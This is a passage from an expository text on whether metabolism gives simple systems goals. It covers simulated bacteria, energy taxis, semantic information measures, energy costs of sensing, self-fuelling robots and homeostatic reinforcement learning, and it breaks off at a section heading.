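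In most of the experiments, 100 bacteria started with very little catalyst, spread evenly over a square 200 units wide. When both resources were concentrated around one point, the bacteria gathered there. A hungry bacterium rarely tumbled and so kept travelling. If it wandered into a rich area, its catalyst built up, and it tumbled so often that it stayed roughly where it was. Egbert and colleagues call this selective stopping. No bacterium compared one place with another or turned towards the food. Woodlice gather in damp places in much the same way, by moving less there. Egbert's doctoral thesis, *Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour*, describes the general strategy as carrying on as before when healthy and doing something else otherwise.

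Other experiments changed what the bacteria could metabolise:

- When a second kind of food was available everywhere, the bacteria no longer gathered around the first, because they had enough catalyst to keep tumbling wherever they were.
- When two kinds of food were in different corners, bacteria gathered at both. Egbert and colleagues then added a chemical that blocked the use of one of them. The bacteria left that corner but continued to gather at the other.
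- When food was the same everywhere but a metabolic poison was concentrated in one area, the bacteria moved away from the poison.
- When the bacteria needed a compound found only in a strip on one side before they could use a food on the other side, only those that had passed through the strip gathered at the food.

The last experiment combined two resources, whose levels rose in perpendicular directions, with a patch of poison. Across 50 runs, the 5,000 bacteria collected where the mixture allowed their metabolism to run well, rather than where either resource was most plentiful. A bacterium that relied on receptors would need one for each substance and some way to combine their signals. Here the metabolism combined the effects of all three, even though none of the bacterium's ancestors had met the poison. In a follow-up, *Behavioral metabolution*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2012)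 argue that a metabolism can therefore evaluate a new situation immediately, for instance when a new compound activates another metabolic pathway, without a sensor for it having to evolve first.

In the model, swimming uses up none of the bacterium's resources, whereas in *E. coli* it takes several per cent of the cell's protein and energy, according to the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Costs and Benefits of Motility in E. coli* (2020). This omission matters because selective stopping makes the hungriest bacteria travel the most. If each run used up catalyst, a long search could kill the bacterium that most needed food. Egbert and colleagues list the energy used in movement among the things that later models should include.

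The bacterium's body also doesn't depend on its metabolism. In the model, running is the default, so a bacterium with no catalyst left would go on swimming. The catalyst affects how the bacterium moves but doesn't build or power the parts that move it. In a real bacterium, metabolism also builds and powers those parts, and a starved cell eventually stops.

### What real bacteria respond to

For decades, biologists had good reason to think that bacteria don't steer in this way. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published experiments on *E. coli* that seemed to show that swimming towards a chemical has nothing to do with metabolising it. Egbert and colleagues list five of his findings. Some chemicals that the bacteria metabolise extensively do not attract them, and some that they can't metabolise do. Chemicals still attract them when another food is present. Chemicals with similar structures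 compete as attractants, while unrelated ones do not. Some mutants no longer swim towards a chemical that they can still metabolise.

All of this makes sense if receptors on the cell's surface detect particular molecules and signal to the flagella. Later research described those receptors and the signalling pathway in detail. Bacteria that swim towards a molecule they can't use also show how following a norm blindly can fail, because they follow a cue that usually leads to food but gain nothing from it.

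The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* shows almost the opposite pattern. Gladys Alexandre, Igor Zhulin and colleagues found that chemicals resembling its foods do not attract it if it can't metabolise them. If its metabolism of one food is blocked, it is no longer attracted to that food but is still attracted to others. The presence of another usable food prevents attraction to all the chemicals tested. Biologists call this energy taxis. *Bacterial energy taxis* (Schweinitzer and Josenhans, 2010) reviews many bacteria that seek out conditions in which their metabolism works best and sense their own energy levels in various ways.

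Even *E. coli* steers partly by its metabolism. Adler reported that glycerol, which *E. coli* metabolises well, does not attract it, but Zhulin and colleagues later observed attraction at similar concentrations. *E. coli* must also use oxygen to be attracted to it, and *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, a photosynthetic bacterium, must metabolise certain sugars before they attract it.

This evidence supports the general idea behind the 2010 model better than it supports the mechanism. In most known cases of energy taxis, the cell detects changes in its energy-releasing reactions and passes the signal through the same kind of pathway that receptors use. Egbert and colleagues call this metabolism-dependent chemotaxis, and distinguish it from metabolism-based chemotaxis, in which the metabolism acts on the flagella directly. Two findings hint that the direct mechanism also exists. *E. coli* cells that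 lack most of the usual signalling machinery can still perform a limited kind of chemotaxis, and fumarate, an ordinary product of metabolism, makes tumbling more likely by acting on the flagellar motor. But in 2010, whether bacteria use fumarate to find food was still untested.

The model's resemblance to *Azospirillum* is weak evidence about bacteria, because Egbert and colleagues set its reaction rates by hand, partly to produce the behaviour that interested them. They present the model as a proof of concept. It shows that a very simple metabolism could produce these patterns without receptors.

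Adler's receptors complicate the metabolic account of agency but do not refute it. A cell can have a norm because of its metabolism and follow it using mechanisms that natural selection tuned. But then only evolutionary history explains why the receptor responds to sugar and not to some other molecule, so Millikan's evolutionary account of norms explains what the receptor is for at least as well as the metabolic account does. Energy taxis fits the metabolic account more closely, because the cell's present condition affects where it goes.

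### Sensing food or sensing oneself

Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, tested whether a cell always does better to monitor its own metabolism, the process it has to keep going. The test used the same protocell equation, with an added rule that the cell bursts if A reaches 8. Food could now be dangerous as well as useful, because above F = 1.45 the upper equilibrium lies beyond the bursting point. The cell could raise or lower its food level by up to 2 units per unit of time, as if by swimming, and Egbert compared four ways of deciding which to do.

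| What the cell senses | How it changes its food level |
|---|---|
| Food | dF/dt = 9.4(1.12 − F) |
| Catalyst | dF/dt = 10(4 − A) |
| Change in catalyst | dF/dt = −10 dA/dt |
| Change in catalyst when A is low, food when A is high | A gradual switch between two rules, centred on A ≈ 2.65 |

To make the comparison fair, he searched for the constants that worked best for each rule. He then tested the rules on 65,536 combinations of starting food and catalyst.

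The food-sensing cell aims for F = 1.12 whatever its condition. At that level, any cell with less than about 2.96 units of catalyst dies. A cell with A = 2 and F = 1.25 needs more food, but it gets less because it aims for 1.12. No fixed target could avoid this problem entirely, because the right amount of food depends on how much catalyst the cell has.

The catalyst-sensing cell responds to its own weakness but not to the amount of food around it. It keeps raising F until A approaches the target of 4. By then there can be so much food that A shoots past 8 before the cell can lower F again. This rule saved the cell from fewer starting points than food-sensing did, so self-monitoring is not inherently better.

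A cell that responds to changes in its catalyst did better than either. The rate of change depends on both A and F, so this one internal signal reflects both. But the rule stops all change, including recovery. Some cells came to rest at the unstable equilibrium, no longer dying but so weak that a small disturbance could kill them.

The switching cell survived from more starting points than any other cell. While its catalyst is low, its target growth rate is about 0.29 instead of zero, so it recovers before food-sensing takes over. In a version with 65,536 simulated bacteria on a food gradient, weak bacteria that used this rule swam to richer food than they could safely live in, grew stronger, and then moved back down the gradient. This fits the evidence that *E. coli* uses both kinds of sensing, though it doesn't show that *E. coli* switches between them like this.

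The ranking depends partly on the rule about bursting. Egbert added it because otherwise the best strategy would have been to get as much food as possible, and he notes that death by overfeeding may be rare or absent in modern bacteria. The comparison in *Bacterial Chemotaxis* includes one limit that comes from the reactions and one that was set by hand, the kind Barandiaran and Egbert criticise. Removing the upper limit would remove the catalyst-sensing cell's main cause of death, but the right food level would still depend on A, because that follows from the reactions.

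Self-monitoring has a clearer advantage when the metabolism itself changes. In *Adapting to Adaptations*, Egbert and Pérez-Mercader (2016) imagined a mutation that halves the rate at which a cell turns food into catalyst. This raises the minimum food level (F) for survival from about 1.1 to 2.19. A cell that senses food and aims for F = 1.2, which used to be ideal, now always dies. A cell that senses its own catalyst level (A) and aims for A = 4 raises its food level until A reaches 4, which now happens at F = 2.2, without needing any information about the mutation.

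They also designed a cell that estimated its food level from changes in its catalyst and aimed for an estimate of 1.2. Before the mutation, it behaved exactly like the food-sensing cell. Afterwards, its estimate was half the true value, so it went on to F = 2.4 and survived. Egbert and Pérez-Mercader tried 729 combinations of reaction rates, each from a twentieth of the original rate to twenty times it, and found that the two self-monitoring cells usually coped much better. They then replaced the reaction with 13 others. Both self-monitoring cells could survive with all 13, but the food-sensing cell could survive with only 5.

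The imitation cell suggests an experiment that changes how two agents' bodies use food. The agents may behave identically until the change, which then reveals which one was responding to its own condition. This does not establish that either has norms of its own, since Egbert and Pérez-Mercader set the survival limits of 0 and 8 "arbitrarily" and chose the target of 4 because it lay halfway between them.

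### What self-production adds

Egbert and colleagues concede that autocatalysis, in which a substance promotes its own production, is "not strictly necessary" for the bacterium's movement in the 2010 model. A simpler reaction, in which food turned into a product that made tumbling more likely, would have given much the same behaviour.

Suppose that the product, P, forms at rate aF and decays at rate bP, so that

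dP/dt = aF − bP.

The only equilibrium is P = aF/b, so P is high wherever food is plentiful. Bacteria that tumble in proportion to P would gather at food, leave it if something blocked the reaction, and move away from a chemical that blocked it. But P would affect only their swimming. Like the sensor voltage in an automatic door, it would control behaviour without its level mattering to the system it controls.

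Autocatalysis makes it possible for starvation to do lasting damage. In the simpler reaction, P recovers whenever food returns, even from zero, but an autocatalytic bacterium that has lost all its catalyst can't make more, however much food it finds. In Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell, where production needs two molecules of A, the damage becomes hard to reverse well before A reaches zero. With autocatalysis, the process that keeps the bacterium near food also makes more of the catalyst, so the movement helps to preserve that process.

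Self-production thus explains little about how the bacterium moves, but it is most of the reason for saying that the movement is good for the bacterium. The 2010 experiments measured movement, so they are weak evidence for the claim about norms. That claim rests on the chemistry and on the argument that a self-producing process sets a standard for itself. Even the chemistry is incomplete, because the catalyst makes neither a membrane nor flagella. In Moreno and Mossio's terms, the bacterium lacks closure of constraints, because its metabolism does not renew the parts that channel its energy into movement.

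### Is a stable state a norm?

At F = 1.4, the protocell equation has two stable states, A = 0, which is death, and A = 7.57. A cell with A = 1 tends towards 0 as reliably as a cell with A = 4 tends towards 7.57. If a norm were just a state that a system tends towards, dying would count as success for the first cell.

Barandiaran and Egbert avoid this by linking the norm to the system's existence. At A = 0, no cell is left to do well or badly. *The Problem of Meaning* describes the broader position of enactivists, who trace mind and agency to how organisms maintain themselves and hold that such norms don't depend on an observer's point of view. A sceptic might answer that the equation treats both stable states alike and that only the observer favours A. But the observer's choice isn't arbitrary, because A, unlike the waste, produces itself.

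But the same analysis would fit a flame, which lasts only if it releases heat at least as fast as it loses it, and goes out below a certain temperature. One could draw viable, precarious and terminal regions for a candle in a draught, with a normative field showing how much the conditions would have to improve. If flames have no goals, a self-produced limit isn't enough to give a system goals.

Perhaps the difference lies in behaviour. In *Behaviour and the Origin of Organisms*, Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues (2023) describe very simple systems that move towards whatever sustains them. One is a simulated patch of a chemical V, which feeds on a second chemical, U, by the reaction 2V + U → 3V. This is the protocell's reaction without the reverse step. If there is more U on one side, the patch grows there and dies away on the other, so it moves towards the U. The patch has no sensor or motor,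 and it moves towards U only because U sustains it.

Real oil droplets can do something similar. A reaction on the droplet's surface changes the surface tension and causes a flow that pushes the droplet. The reaction works better in alkaline water, so the droplet tends to turn towards more alkaline areas. Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues argue that if acid helped the reaction instead, the droplet would head for acid. They add that the surface chemistry, not the droplet, is fragile and self-preserving, since the droplet would last without it.

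A grass fire also passes this test. It spreads into unburnt grass, which feeds it, and dies out where the grass has burnt. Icecaps pass a weaker version, since ice reflects sunlight, which cools the surroundings and helps the ice last. Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues use the icecap as an example and draw on an argument by their co-author Inman Harvey. He argues that, under broad conditions, if a system affects something its survival depends on, the effect can widen the range of conditions in which it survives but can't narrow it. If he is right, self-stabilisation is too common to amount to a norm by itself. Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues take no position on where agency begins.

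The moving patch also has no response that could be late or mistaken, because its movement is just its uneven growth. Barandiaran and Egbert's swimming protocell could make mistakes, but only because its food-sensing was separate from its metabolism, which therefore did not affect where it went. The 2010 bacterium is more promising than either because its metabolism affects its swimming without being the same process. A hungry bacterium can therefore swim away from food that would have saved it.

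Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues also describe a related model that comes closer to what people usually mean by a need. A simulated disc must make two intermediate substances from two foods in different places, and it moves towards whichever side of its body is making more of the final product. After feeding in one place, it runs short of the substance made from the other food, so it heads there, and it keeps going back and forth. If the other substance became the scarce one on the way, the disc would turn round. Unlike a grass fire, which burns into whatever fuel is next to it, the disc can move in opposite directions from the same spot, depending on what it lacks. *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* reports the same kind of movement between two resources in a simulated droplet.

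## How can we measure what matters to a system that must stay alive?

The simulated disc that needs two foods heads for whichever it is short of. Its designers could tell which food's location mattered at any moment because they had written its chemistry. A real bacterium or bird registers many facts about its surroundings, and it is much harder to tell which ones help keep it alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a test for any physical system. If scrambling some of the information that the system has about its surroundings makes it less able to go on existing, that information was meaningful to it.

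Claude Shannon's information theory measures correlation rather than meaning. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A tree's rings share mutual information with past rainfall, whether or not that helps the tree. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this syntactic information, and they call the part that helps a system keep existing semantic information.

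Economists measure the value of information by how much it helps someone reach a goal, such as a trader's profit, but an observer has to supply the goal. Evolutionary accounts like Millikan's don't need an observer. In these accounts, a small black spot means a fly to a frog because snapping at such spots fed the frog's ancestors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject both approaches, the evolutionary one because it can't cover a protocell or a synthetic organism that has no history of selection.

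### Scrambling what a system knows

Their measure starts with a viability function, V, which gives a system's "degree of existence" after a chosen time τ. They set it to negative entropy:

V = −S = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is then in state x. A system that is certain to be in one particular state has V = 0. If it is equally likely to be in any of eight states, V = −3 bits.

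Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose entropy because viable states are so rare. They cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium can form about 2^46,000,000 times as many arrangements as there are living ones. If a system has N possible states and n viable ones, the probability that it is in a viable state is at most about

(log₂ N − S) / (log₂ N − log₂ n).

With N = 2^100, n = 2^10 and an entropy of 82 bits, that probability can't be much more than 18/90, or 20 per cent. Low entropy is therefore necessary for survival but doesn't guarantee it.

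The value of information is the system's viability with the information minus its viability without it:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

To scramble all of this information, one keeps the same systems and environments but pairs them at random. Rocks swapped between fields are just as intact a year later, so the information has almost no value to them. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air is also much the same an hour later. But if birds that remember where they hid food in a forest are moved to random places, they can't find their stores, and more of them die within the year. Hurricanes and birds both need a flow of energy, but only the birds' survival depends on information about where to find it.

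Scrambling all of the information shows that some of it matters, but not which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has 1 bit of information about which of two equally likely places contains its food, and 1,000 bits about things that make no difference to it. They consider every way of blurring this information, by treating some states of the environment as the same, and look for the one that removes the most bits without changing viability. Here it removes the 1,000 irrelevant bits and keeps the 1 that locates the food. The amount of information left is the amount of semantic information.

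They also simulated an agent in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. The agent knows which one, so it has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information. Because it can eat from a neighbouring place, it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, in one of the middle three places or at the right end, with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. This takes about 1.37 bits. The value of the information after five steps is 22.1 bits.

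That second figure depends heavily on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's assumption that a dead agent has 100 bits of internal entropy, which they made because there are many more ways to be dead than alive. A larger number would have raised the value of the information without changing the agent's behavior. The amount of semantic information would have stayed at 1.37 bits, so it is the more reliable result.

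In another version the agent moves away from the food. The amount is again 1.37 bits, but the value is −13.7 bits, because the agent would do better knowing nothing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that negative values let their theory account for misrepresentation, which philosophers expect to be possible for anything that has meaning. But this agent is right about where the food is and still goes the wrong way, so a negative value shows that information is harmful, not that it is false.

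### A forager with a faulty sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a forager that is closer to a real animal than Bénichou and Redner's random walker. The forager moves at constant speed in a square 100 units wide, where a unit is the distance from which it can collect food. The square starts with 1,000 items of food, and new items appear as old ones decay. The forager starts with half a tank of fuel, and each item adds a tenth of a tank. A full tank lasts for 20 units of travel. When its sensor detects food within 4 units, the forager turns towards the food and moves in a straight line until it collects something.

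Sowinski and colleagues used expected lifetime as the viability function instead of negative entropy. They scrambled the forager's information by making its sensor inaccurate. At noise level η, the sensed direction can be off by up to 180 × η degrees either way, with every error in that range equally likely. Each detection then provides log₂(1/η) bits, which is 1 bit at η = 1/2 and 0 bits at η = 1. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

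Small errors made almost no difference. The forager collects anything within 1 unit of its path, so it can aim up to 14.5 degrees away from food at the edge of its range and still get it. The threshold is therefore

η = (1/π) arcsin(1/4) ≈ 0.08,

or about 3.6 bits per detection. With a sensor at least this good, a run lasted about 15 times as long as a full tank would. With a worse sensor, the forager began to miss food and its lifetime fell sharply. With no directional information at all, it lasted only about 0.83 of a full tank. (It still ran into enough food by chance to replace 40 per cent of the fuel it burned.)

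Even errors below the threshold shorten life slightly, because the forager takes a slightly longer path to its food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition allows no loss of viability, so all the sensor's information would be meaningful, and a perfect sensor provides infinitely many bits. Sowinski and colleagues instead look for the point where each extra bit adds most to expected lifetime. According to their formula, the loss at the threshold is no more than about 4 per cent. This threshold is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about how much loss matters.

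The threshold stayed the same when they changed the forager's speed or gave it other ways to search, such as wandering at random until it detected food. They present this as evidence that the result is robust, but it also means the threshold has little to do with staying alive. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the collecting and sensing distances, so it would be the same in a game where the forager scored a point for each item and could never starve. The forager's fuel consumption affects how much harm a miss does, but not how accurately the forager has to aim.

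### What information costs

The forager's sensor uses no energy, and the forager burns fuel at the same rate however well it senses and however fast it moves. But any real sensor needs energy, and physics sets a minimum. By Landauer's bound, reducing a system's entropy by one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this with the value of knowing where a hamburger is. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places and a system has time to visit only one. Without information it finds the hamburger half the time, so one bit about the location gains it half a million joules on average, more than 10^26 times the minimum energy needed to acquire the bit. For the agent in the row of five places, they divide the value of its information, 22.1 bits, by the 2.32 bits it has, and find a benefit about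 9.5 times the minimum needed to acquire that information. They stress that a real system might use much more than the minimum, or that something else might supply what is needed.

Even the minimum energy needed to erase a measurement can add up if a system measures often. *An Informational Route to Negative Mobility* (2026) considers a controller that stores each measurement in memory and must later erase it. As the interval between measurements shrinks towards zero, the power needed for erasing grows without limit, while the mechanical output stays finite. A controller of this design would therefore use more energy than it produced if it measured continuously.

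An agent also has to act on its information. Cocconi, Mahault and Piro (2026), in *Nonequilibrium energetics of sensing and actuation by a smart active particle*, calculated the separate costs of moving, sensing and steering for a simulated particle that tries to stay near a target. An internal sensor points towards the target with some random error, and the particle steers towards whatever direction the sensor indicates. Three of their results matter here:

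- When the sensor responds quickly, the cost of sensing equals the rate at which information flows into the sensor.
- The sensor uses energy even when the steering is too weak to have any effect.
- The cheapest way to achieve a given accuracy spends similar amounts on sensing and steering. When steering is weak, halving the particle's typical distance from the target doubles the combined cost.

If Sowinski and colleagues' forager had to spend energy on its sensor in this way, its lifetime would probably peak near the threshold instead of levelling off, because further bits would use fuel and bring in hardly any extra food.

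Memory can have a cost as well. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, studied how much work an ideal agent can extract from an environment that responds to it. In their simplest example, the agent sends a 0 or a 1 each round. If it sends 0, it always gets 0 back; if it sends 1, it gets 0 or 1 with equal probability. The most work it can extract per round, in units of kT ln 2, is

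(uncertainty about its action) − (uncertainty about the reply),

where both are in bits and take the agent's memory into account. Remembering its action makes the reply easier to predict, which reduces the second term. But it also removes all uncertainty about the action, so the first term falls to zero and the agent can't gain any work. The best agent remembers nothing and sends 0 about 71 per cent of the time, which yields about 0.27 units per round.

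When an agent's actions don't affect its environment, the most efficient agents are those that predict best. Fiderer and colleagues prove that this isn't true in general once actions affect what comes next. Their limits apply to idealised machines, but some parts of cells come fairly close to such limits. They cite a finding that the energy ribosomes use to decode genetic instructions when building proteins is within a factor of ten of Landauer's bound.

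Real bacteria seem to manage with little information. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, describes work by Henry Mattingly and colleagues, who combined single-cell measurements with a model to estimate that *E. coli* uses only about 1 per cent of the information available to it. An ideal cell would climb a chemical gradient a few times faster. In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), Endres argues that averaging over time lets even such an inefficient cell navigate reliably. The review *Cell sensing* (2026) suggests that other needs may take priority, and notes that active sensing requires energy. These findings don't show that the other 99 per cent is meaningless in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense. Climbing speed is only a rough guide to survival, so showing that would require comparing how long bacteria survive with and without the information, after accounting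 for the energy needed to obtain it.

### Does the measure find goals or assume them?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the scientist analysing a system chooses its viability function. This looks like the fault they found in economists' measures, where an observer supplies the goal. They reply that a viability function has to apply to anything, from a rock to a galaxy, whereas a trader's utility function applies only to trading. They add that a system must keep existing for a while to pursue almost any goal, and that it may be possible to derive viability from the states a system tends towards.

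Later papers make a stronger claim. Sowinski and colleagues say that viability is defined from within the system. In *The Physics of Life* (2025), Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, say that it emerges from how an agent and its environment behave. But Sowinski and colleagues chose lifetime as the measure and wrote the rule that an empty tank ends it, even though nobody chose how long each forager would live. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) lists other candidates for the viability function, such as how far a system is from its stationary state. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) broadens the definition to information that a system needs to achieve its goal or maintain its existence. The designers of a drug delivery system set its goal, so the broader definition brings back the derived norms that the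 theory was meant to avoid.

The measure therefore assumes that survival is the final goal and identifies what serves it. It can show that a forager needs to know the direction of food to within 14.5 degrees, which is useful if nobody knows how the forager works, but it can't show that the forager has any goal besides survival. A Pacific salmon finds the river where it hatched partly by remembering the river's smell, then spawns and dies. If scrambling that memory would have kept the salmon at sea and alive for longer, the measure would count the memory as harmful. A biologist could choose the salmon's lineage as the system instead, but would have to know already that reproduction mattered.

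Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, objects that information can be important without affecting its bearer's survival. The Buddha's teachings changed the world, but the Buddha might have lived just as long without them. Bartlett instead measures how much scrambling the information changes the future of the whole system, divided by the number of bits scrambled. This measure does not depend on viability, but it also no longer requires that information matter *to* something. The exact position of a loose boulder above a village could score highly, even though it doesn't matter to the boulder.

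Low entropy is also an imperfect stand-in for survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a system can have low entropy in the wrong state, and that a human who turned into a rhinoceros would count as staying in existence because both have low entropy. The first problem is serious in Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell, where every dead cell has the same amount of catalyst, A = 0, while living cells vary. If a modeller records only A, a population of dead cells has the lowest possible entropy and so the highest possible viability. The modeller can solve this by giving the dead state extra internal entropy, as in the row of five places, but only after deciding which state is death.

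A more direct option is to define viability as the probability that the system is in a viable state. But scientists seldom know which states are viable, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert call finding out for *E. coli* "an incredibly challenging problem". It is easy for the protocell, because the limits of viability follow from the reaction equation. The two approaches then complement each other, since scrambling shows which information the cell needs to stay within those limits.

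The scientist also chooses the timescale, the boundary of the system and the range of environments. A bird that forgets where it stored food will probably survive the next hour, so its memory has almost no value over that timescale. The hurricane scored low because it moved only between places with warm water. If the range included cold seas, a storm's strength would carry information about the water beneath it, since strong storms tend to be over warm water. Pairing storms and seas at random would then put some strong storms over cold water, where they would weaken, so hurricanes might also count as having meaningful information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second version of the measure scrambles only the information a system acquires over time. This version might exclude the storm, but they don't work out the case.

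Some applications avoid the problem of how to scramble by not scrambling. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) studies a model planet whose daisies affect its temperature, and measures only the correlations between the daisies and their environment. Without scrambling, however, we cannot tell which of those correlations keep the daisies alive.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest letting a computer search for the boundaries and timescales that give the most semantic information. A physical system would then be an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of this information. This would remove some of the scientist's choices, but it would also count machines whose norms plainly come from their designers. For example, a weather station might fold away its instruments when its wind gauge detects a storm. If someone scrambled the gauge's readings, a storm would sooner or later wreck the station,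 so the readings have a high value by this measure. Yet an engineer designed the station to protect itself, and it neither builds nor repairs any of its parts. The measure deliberately leaves out a system's origin, and it doesn't test whether the system produces itself. It can show that the station needs the readings to survive, but not whether survival is the station's own goal.

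## How does an energy budget become a goal for a single agent?

In 1962 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot that has to find its own power. His "fungus eater" works alone on a distant planet, collecting uranium ore for its makers and running on the fungi that grow there. It has to keep choosing between looking for ore and looking for fungi, because it would soon run out of power if it looked only for ore and would be useless to its makers if it looked only for fungi.

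### Robots that have to refuel

The zoologist David McFarland described a self-sufficient robot as repeating a cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. The robot must avoid any point from which it can't recover, and such a point can come long before its battery is empty. A robot that uses one unit of energy per metre and is 30 metres from its charger has to turn back while it still has 30 units. At 29 units it still runs but can no longer recover, much like the protocell in its terminal region.

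Refuelling also takes time away from work. *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) studies animals and robots that can't work and collect energy at the same time, so they must choose how much to collect before returning to work. If work is worth less the later it gets done, a full charge isn't always best, but shorter charges mean more trips to the charger.

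In all these cases refuelling is an instrumental goal. The robot doesn't have to learn it, because an engineer can program it to go to the charger when its battery falls to a set level.

The EcoBots, robots built in Bristol, run on food instead of recharging from the mains as most robots do. Their power comes from microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and pass electrons to an electrode. *Artificial Metabolism* (Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman) presented the idea as a step towards robots that supply all their own energy. *Imitating metabolism* (Ieropoulos and Greenman) showed that the cells could power a small robot that moved towards light in pulses. The cells produce so little power that the robot has to stop and store charge between brief movements. The first EcoBot ran on sugar and the second on dead flies, and the third could also get rid of its waste.

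The metabolism in an EcoBot belongs to its bacteria. They use the food to maintain themselves and multiply, while the robot gets electricity that turns its wheels but doesn't repair its parts. If the food runs out for long enough, the bacteria die and the robot stands still until someone replaces them.

*Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* (Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues, 2010) investigated in simulation how such a power supply affects behaviour. *Microbial fuel cell driven behavioral dynamics in robot simulations* (Montebelli, Lowe and colleagues) had already introduced a realistic model of the fuel cells that needed little computing power. Lowe and colleagues evolved controllers for a robot that had to manage two resources, guided by what it saw and by the state of its fuel cells. The robots evolved two workable strategies, each with a regular internal rhythm that the paper compares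 to motivation. Changing the metabolic limits under which the robots had evolved reduced their ability to anticipate, even when the new limits were much looser.

The result suggests that the fuel cells' limits had shaped how the robot acted, because looser limits should have helped it if the cells had only held it back. Lowe and colleagues conclude that grounding a robot's motivation in its energy supply is critical to adaptive behaviour and cognition, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. Evolution fits a controller to every stable feature of a body, so changing the size of the wheels might also have disrupted these robots' behaviour.

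### From need to reward

A robot that learns during its own lifetime needs some signal of which actions to repeat. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn whatever reduces a drive such as hunger or thirst. Reinforcement learning has better learning methods than Hull's theory but takes the reward as given. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combined Hull's idea with reinforcement learning by computing the reward from the state of the body.

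Suppose a body has N essential variables, such as glucose and temperature, with current levels h₁ to h_N and set points h₁* to h_N*. The drive D is the distance between the body's state and its set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|^n + … + |h_N* − h_N|^n)^(1/m).

The constants n and m control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls:

r = β(D_t − D_{t+1}).

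Here β only sets the scale of the reward, and Keramati and Gutkin leave it out, which amounts to setting it at 1.

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is its distance from the set point, squared. A meal of 3 units then earns different rewards depending on how hungry the agent is:

- If the agent is 6 units short, its drive falls from 36 to 9 and the reward is 27.
- If it is 3 units short, its drive falls from 9 to 0 and the reward is 9.
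- If it is full, its drive rises from 0 to 9 and the reward is −9.

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the same food is more rewarding to a hungrier agent, and too much food is a punishment. An agent that is 3 units short gets a reward of 9 from a meal of 3 units, 0 from a meal of 6 and −7 from a meal of 7. Several earlier models instead multiplied the size of a meal by the agent's hunger, so a bigger meal was always better. Keramati and Gutkin propose using this difference to test their theory on animals. For an artificial agent, though, the penalty for excess is a design choice, like Egbert's rule that his simulated cell bursts when it has too much catalyst. If the budget stands for money, a surplus probably does no harm.

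The value of the meal also depends on the agent's other needs. If the agent is 6 units short of water as well as food, the meal reduces the agent's drive from about 50.9 to 37.1, so the reward is 13.8 instead of 27. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

The formula also makes the agent cautious. An agent that is 6 units short of food earns a reward of 27 from a guaranteed meal of 3 units. A gamble with equal chances of 6 units or nothing provides the same amount of food on average, but its mean reward is 18. In a simulation with two compartments that supplied the same average amount of energy, Keramati and Gutkin's agent learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

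### Why seeking reward keeps the agent stable

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its long-run distance from its set points, provided that it discounts the future. Discounting means that a reward t steps away counts for only γ^t of its value, where γ is less than 1. If time passes in steps and β = 1, the proof takes one line. Each drive level appears twice in the total, once as the end of one step and once as the start of the next, so that

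r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it can increase its total reward only by reducing the sum in brackets, its discounted drive from then on.

The result fails without discounting (γ = 1). All the drive levels except the first and last cancel when the rewards are summed, so the total doesn't depend on how long the agent spends near starvation in between. Suppose the agent is 6 units short and can eat 6 units either now or ten steps later. Without discounting, its total reward is 36 either way. With γ = 0.9, the total is still 36 if it eats now, but only about 12.6 if it waits.

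Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount rewards to stay stable, and offer this as a reason they do. But the need for discounting comes from defining reward as a *change* in drive. An agent that received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would have a reason to eat early even if it valued every step of a fixed lifetime equally.

The original theory also departs from a living body by holding the internal state constant when the agent does nothing, as Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*. An agent that reached its set point could stay there forever without acting. In their version, the internal state keeps changing by itself, so the agent has to keep eating. It also grows tired and must rest. The agent begins without knowing how its body works and learns this from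 experience. This is closer to what Jonas meant by needful freedom, although the decay is itself programmed.

### When reward and need come apart

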